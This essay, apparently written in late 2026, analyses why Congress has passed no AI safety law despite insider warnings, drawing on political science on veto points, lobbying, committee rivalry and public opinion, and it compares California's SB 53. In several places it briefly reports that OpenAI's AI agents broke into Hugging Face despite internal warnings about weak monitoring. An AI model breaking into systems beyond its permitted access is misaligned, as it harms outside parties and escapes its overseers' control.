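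There are other reasons to be careful about applying this research to AI. A tornado warning turns out to be right or wrong within about an hour. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so his warning has not failed yet. Because he said "could", it would not strictly have failed if everyone were alive in 2031, but many people would probably count it as a false alarm. They might do so even if companies or governments had heeded the warning and prevented the disaster.

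Coxon's post reached far more people than earlier resignation posts did, so the public does not seem to be tuning out insiders so far, as a simple cry-wolf effect would predict. But view counts don't measure belief, and some readers may have believed the post less because they had heard similar warnings before.

Anyone alive to check past warnings of extinction will find that none has come true so far, and this would be the case even if the danger were high. Smaller predictions are a fairer test of insiders' judgement. Fears about GPT-2 were largely mistaken, but the two OpenAI employees who complained to executives about poor monitoring were right about a weakness that mattered within months.

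## Why legislators do not act on the warnings they receive

Members of Congress learned of those two employees' complaints from a newspaper more than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can't be blamed for not acting on them sooner. In most other cases since 2021, however, legislators heard the warning early, often from the insider in person, and Congress still passed no law in response.

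The table compares the cases up to early December 2026.

| Case | Evidence | Route to legislators | Corroboration | Company's response | Legislative result | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen, 2021 | Internal research | Press, then Senate testimony | The documents, and later other former employees | Said the press had misread the research | Each chamber passed its own version of KOSA; no law | Agreement between the chambers on a platform's duties |
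| OpenAI insiders, 2024 | Exit contracts; recollection and judgement about safety | Press, a letter to Senator Grassley, a Senate hearing | Signed papers for the contracts, little for the rest | Apologised and dropped most of the exit terms | Whistleblower bill in 2025; no law | Committee, then an attempt at unanimous consent |
| Employees for SB 1047, 2024 | Opinion | Public statement while the governor decided | Around 120 signatories | OpenAI opposed the bill; Anthropic took no side | Veto; a narrower state law in 2025 | The governor's signature |
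| OpenAI monitoring emails, 2026 | Specific internal complaint | The New York Times, after the break-in | The emails and the break-in itself | Said it took security seriously | Letters from House Democrats; no law | Reaching a legislator |
| Coxon, 2026 | Forecast | Post on X and interviews | Colleagues agreed; no documents | Neither company denied the substance | Calls for votes on several bills; no law | Agreement on a remedy, then the House floor |

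Only Haugen's documents led to floor votes in both chambers of Congress, which suggests that checkable evidence helps. But her case has had five years to get that far, while Coxon's has had three months.

### Not hearing, not believing and not agreeing

A legislator may never hear a warning, may hear it but not believe it, or may believe it but want a different law from the one her colleagues want. Better channels for whistleblowers would help only with the first problem, and better evidence would help with the second. To resolve the third, legislators have to bargain with each other.

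*Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, in Hindustan Times, quotes Sam Silverman, a policy adviser who thought Coxon's resignation was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". That may be true of many members, but Saunders had testified to the Senate two years earlier. Some members were also already uneasy. At a private session earlier in 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked a panel of experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an article posted by Rep. Min's office. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026, "The challenge is not a lack of congressional interest."

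Disbelief is an obstacle in some offices, including the president's. Luján took a middle position and wanted Congress to examine the warnings seriously without assuming that every prediction would come true. A legislator with that view can vote for mandatory testing, but probably not for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Disagreement about the remedy is the easiest of the three to document. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put in a final bill, whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needed a new committee. Child safety bills had already met the same problem. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) described a House subcommittee where both parties supported many narrow bills but disagreed over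 preemption and enforcement in KOSA.

A legislator's bills don't reliably show what she believes. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in 1974 that members of Congress win votes by taking popular positions, whether or not anything passes. A member can introduce an AI safety bill, expect it to fail and still get credit from voters at home.

### Crowded agendas and short windows

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known theory of how issues reach the agenda after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In his account, a law becomes possible when three things happen at once: officials are paying attention to a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action. He called this a *policy window*. It usually closes quickly, because attention moves on or people feel they have dealt with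 the problem by talking about it.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied nuclear power and other issues over several decades and found that policy stayed stable for long periods, then changed rapidly. Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once and leaves the rest to specialists. Policy can change quickly when the public image of an issue changes and legislators who don't usually deal with it take it up, as happened with nuclear power in the 1970s.

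September 2026 looks like one of Kingdon's windows. A dramatic event had drawn attention to the problem, several bills already existed, and 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards, as Saxena reported. Johnson kept the recess. By the time members returned in November, much of the discussion of AI had shifted to the scandal at Nvidia. The agenda for 2027 is also crowded. Before the election, House Democrats promised investigations of the Trump administration and laws to reduce the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *Democrats are promising a big agenda. Their unity is already being tested*.

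The theory fits KOSA badly, because that bill has had attention, a finished text and sympathetic majorities several times since 2022. Kingdon's account is also hard to test, because people usually decide whether a window was open after they know whether a law passed. September 2026 will look like the start of a burst of change if Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, and like a missed chance if it doesn't.

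### Veto points

The political scientist George Tsebelis showed why laws change little when many people can block a bill. Each of them will accept only changes that he prefers to the existing law, so with every additional person, the set of changes acceptable to all gets smaller or stays the same. Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to Congress and argued that the members who matter most are the senator who casts the sixtieth vote to end debate and the members whose votes decide whether a presidential veto survives.

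This explains much of the difficulty KOSA faced, since it had 75 cosponsors in the Senate but still needed floor time from the majority leader and agreement from the House. A Senate rule change proposed by Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, might have helped. It would speed up floor consideration of bipartisan bills that a committee has approved, if two-thirds of senators then vote for them. KOSA's cosponsors alone would have exceeded that threshold. Chris Van Hollen endorsed the idea during his campaign to lead the Senate Democrats, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026), but he lost to Chuck Schumer.

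Veto points don't fully explain inaction, because some technology bills get past them. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections against higher electricity costs from data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The Take It Down Act had identifiable victims and a narrow remedy, and no powerful group in either party wanted a rival version. Veto points hinder a bill most when people who agree on the problem disagree about the solution.

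### Committee rivalry

Committee chairs get much of their power from jurisdiction, meaning the right to handle bills on a subject. A chair who gives up jurisdiction over AI to a new committee loses hearings, publicity and influence. Jay Obernolte, who was pushing for a select committee in the House, told Axios (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away".

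The same resistance appeared in the Senate in November 2026, after John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

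Rivalry also affects who writes the law. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, not to Obernolte, the Miami Herald reported. Saxena noted that Obernolte and Trahan split up their 269-page draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees.

Congress has had trouble with divided committee oversight before. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks counted 88 committees and subcommittees that oversaw the Department of Homeland Security. It urged Congress to reduce the number drastically, but Congress largely did not do so.

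But rivalry between committees better explains why bills are delayed than why they fail. KOSA failed even though it clearly belonged to the Senate Commerce Committee, which approved it repeatedly. Having several committees can even help advocates, since one chairman may be interested in a proposal that another ignores. Grassley's whistleblower bill may benefit from a new chairman. It has sat in the Senate health and labour committee since 2025, and WFTV reported that Bernie Sanders, who wants far stricter measures on AI, is likely to chair that committee from January.

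### Lobbying and election money

Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each company, according to federal filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published a total of about $7.5 million. The companies use two different accounting methods, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

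Adding the first-half totals from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings lobbying spending over nine months to about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI. Anthropic reported at least $50,000 for a quarter in 2023, when it first registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older companies still spend more. Google regularly reports over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all clients in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

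Much more money went into the 2026 elections, from both sides. *Super PACs* are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them concentrated on AI. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed federal election records.

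| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules in place of state ones | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, with half of the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
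| Primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The network itself reported the $125 million figure for 2025. Its main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly in its filing, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

These figures don't show that money bought votes. Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores lost although the side supporting him spent almost twice as much. Groups also tend to give to people who already agree with them, and some recipients don't stay in line. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds in Florida, who then came out for state AI rules that its donors opposed. It endorsed Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super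 PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, and five months later he announced a bill on controlling rogue AI agents. (It would have a standards agency write guidelines, so it may not have worried the donors much.)

A lobbying report is even less informative than an election filing. It names the bills a company discussed, but Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) noted that it does not show whether the company supported or opposed a particular clause. For example, Anthropic has lobbied on AI safety standards, and it wants some of them.

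Researchers have also had difficulty showing that campaign donations affect votes in Congress. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of the question, and most had found no reliable effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found stronger evidence that money buys access. In their experiment, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others.

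Studies of votes may also miss lobbying that prevents a vote. A company that wants no law succeeds if its lobbyists persuade one committee chairman not to schedule a hearing. Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 federal issues from around 2000 and found that the better-funded side did not win much more often. But in most cases policy did not change over four years, which favors those who prefer the existing law.

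Preemption is a good test of the AI lobby's strength, because many companies want Congress to block state AI laws and Congress has not done so. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on such laws from a budget bill, and an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office said that Congress had "repeatedly shot down" similar efforts while the companies were expanding their lobbying. The industry's money has not overcome the veto points in Congress when the industry wanted a new law, though it probably helps more when the aim is to prevent one.

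Insiders can affect this money too. Greg Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested the campaign against Bores.

### The race with China

If one country slows down alone, its rival may catch up, so each has a reason to continue even if both would prefer to slow down. "Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this situation mathematically. In the model, teams can move faster by taking less care, and the danger grows as they become more afraid of one another's victory. The model supports Johnson's fear about a one-sided pause, but it also implies that an agreement between the rivals would be valuable. In September, Luján and Van Hollen asked Trump to negotiate with China on standards for the most advanced AI models.

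Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that competition with China was the argument he heard against safety rules. That argument surely affects votes on a pause, but it can't explain why KOSA failed, since Instagram's autoplay settings won't decide the competition with China. It is also a poor reason to oppose Grassley's bill, because an employee's letter to a senator does not slow down the training of a model.

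### Expert disagreement and technical knowledge

When experts disagree, a legislator who does not want to act can find one who supports inaction. The companies' critics have made this easier by arguing that warnings of extinction are marketing. Yet governments, including Congress, have acted on disputed science before. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, well before scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. The Senate overwhelmingly passed the Kids Online Safety Act about seven months after the National Academies found that the evidence did not establish that social media harms adolescents in general.

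The disagreement about AI is also narrower than it looks. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and one who puts it at zero can both accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Liccardo said that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

Legislators may not understand the technology well enough to choose between proposals. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions for more than twenty years. Luján complained in his letter that AI was moving faster than Congress's "technical capacity can consistently evaluate and respond", as MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* reported. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) found that the Senate's sergeant at arms lets staff use three basic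 chatbots but has not approved AI agents, the kind of system that caused the July incidents. There are good security reasons for this caution, but it means that many Senate aides have never used the technology their bills cover.

Lobbying can be more effective when legislators lack the capacity to do their own research and drafting. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and draft text that an overworked office can't produce. AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, so they have a lot to offer these legislators.

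Members with technical training have made no more progress on AI legislation than their colleagues. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, but the detailed bill he wrote with Trahan has not had a floor vote. The House allows some uses of tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has passed no more AI safety laws than the Senate.

### Does majority opinion move policy?

By September 2025 Gallup had found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development (cited in Gold (2025), *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The lack of a law is surprising if one expects Congress to do what most people want, but political scientists disagree about how closely Congress follows majority opinion.

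In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the most commonly cited study on this question. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90 percent of the population, scored how strongly major interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government made it within four years.

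Taken alone, middle-income support was associated with a higher chance of policy change. But that association almost disappeared when Gilens and Page used a statistical model to estimate each group's effect while holding the others constant. On a common scale, the effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for the average citizen, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Critics objected that the middle class and the rich want mostly the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that the model could greatly underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the original questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47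 percent. Peter Enns added that if the two groups' opinions are similar, a government that listened only to the rich would still do much of what the middle class wanted.

Gilens replied that it is a poor kind of democracy when people get what they want because richer people happen to want it too. He's right that this would not be influence, but the critics showed that the 2014 study can't establish that ordinary people lack influence.

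Gilens and Page also found that even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43 percent of the time. This finding matters more for AI, and it doesn't depend on separating the rich from everyone else. Counting four years from Gallup's poll, AI safety rules had a little less than an even chance of becoming law by September 2029, if they are typical of popular proposals. One year without a law is therefore weak evidence that Congress is ignoring the public on AI in particular.

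Legislators may be more likely to follow public opinion on issues that get more attention. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across the American states and found that laws matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on issues that received more attention. Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns in the summer of 2026. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg after the election that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending, according to NDTV Profit. Jacquez works for a progressive advocacy group, and it is too early to tell whether he is right about the new Congress.

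### Good reasons not to act

A legislator who declines to act on a warning may be doing her job properly. Coxon made a forecast and said he had seen no misconduct on safety at Anthropic. Even if she fully believes his forecast, she still has to decide whether to vote for audits, a shutdown switch or a ban, and she can't tell from it which would work.

A legislator may also have no way to check what an insider says, because the companies hold most of the evidence. That is a reason to doubt a particular claim, but it doesn't justify opposing every law. The less she can verify, the stronger the case for inspections, incident reports and protected disclosures.

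Laws passed in haste can do harm. In 2018, after hearing moving accounts of sex trafficking, Congress voted almost unanimously for a law against websites that promote prostitution. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office found that federal prosecutors had used the new offence only once. Sex workers reported that they had lost websites they used to screen out dangerous clients. A badly written AI law would also be hard to correct, because a repeal must pass the same veto points as any other bill.

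The government may not need a new law for every danger. According to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration imposed export controls in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded information about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, Infobae reported, and California is suing OpenAI under existing state law. These powers are broader than many people assumed, but members of both parties questioned the legal basis for the export controls, and without a specific AI statute, a president can also choose not to block a release.

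By waiting, Congress could learn from the state laws and from California's first report on AI whistleblowers, due in 2027. But the philosopher of technology David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control while it is new and nobody knows what harm it will do, and that by the time people know, changing it has become expensive. If the insiders are right about extinction, nobody will be able to learn from the mistake.

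These reasons are strong against Sanders's permanent ban, which relies heavily on a forecast and would do great harm if the forecast were wrong, but much weaker against Grassley's bill. A senator can vote to protect employees who report dangers without believing that AI will kill anyone. The bill would also help Congress check insiders' claims, and senators have been able to study it since May 2025. Its vague definitions and the risk to trade secrets are reasons to amend it.

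### What California did differently

California passed a law on catastrophic risk and AI whistleblowers while Congress was still holding hearings. The state has fewer veto points than the federal government. In 2025 Democrats held three quarters of the seats in each chamber, a simple majority could pass the bill, and the governor was also a Democrat. Most other explanations for inaction apply about equally to both places, since California's legislators faced the same disagreement among experts, the same companies' lobbyists and a similar public.

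However, single-party government did not guarantee that a bill would become law. Democrats also controlled California's government in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Republicans controlled Utah's government in 2026, but HB 286 failed there after the White House objected.

The main difference between SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, was the remedy. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 makes companies publish safety plans and follow them. Newsom had also asked a group of experts what a law should contain. Because he could sign or veto whatever followed, their report gave Wiener a good idea of what he would accept. Congress had expert advice too, in a Senate roadmap in May 2024 and a House task force report that December, but nobody in Washington had given it a comparable signal about a safety law.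 Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the Senate's lack of progress partly on Schumer's decision to hold his 2023 forums in private. Public hearings might have made the issue better known, but KOSA stalled despite having plenty of them.

Lobbyists could not stop SB 53, but to judge by Wiener's late concessions, they had a lot to do with how little it requires.

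Newsom and Wiener agreed on SB 53 without having to agree on the chance that AI will kill everyone. The area of agreement Liccardo described suggests that a modest federal bill on disclosure and audits could work the same way. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act goes further, and Obernolte has not agreed to it.
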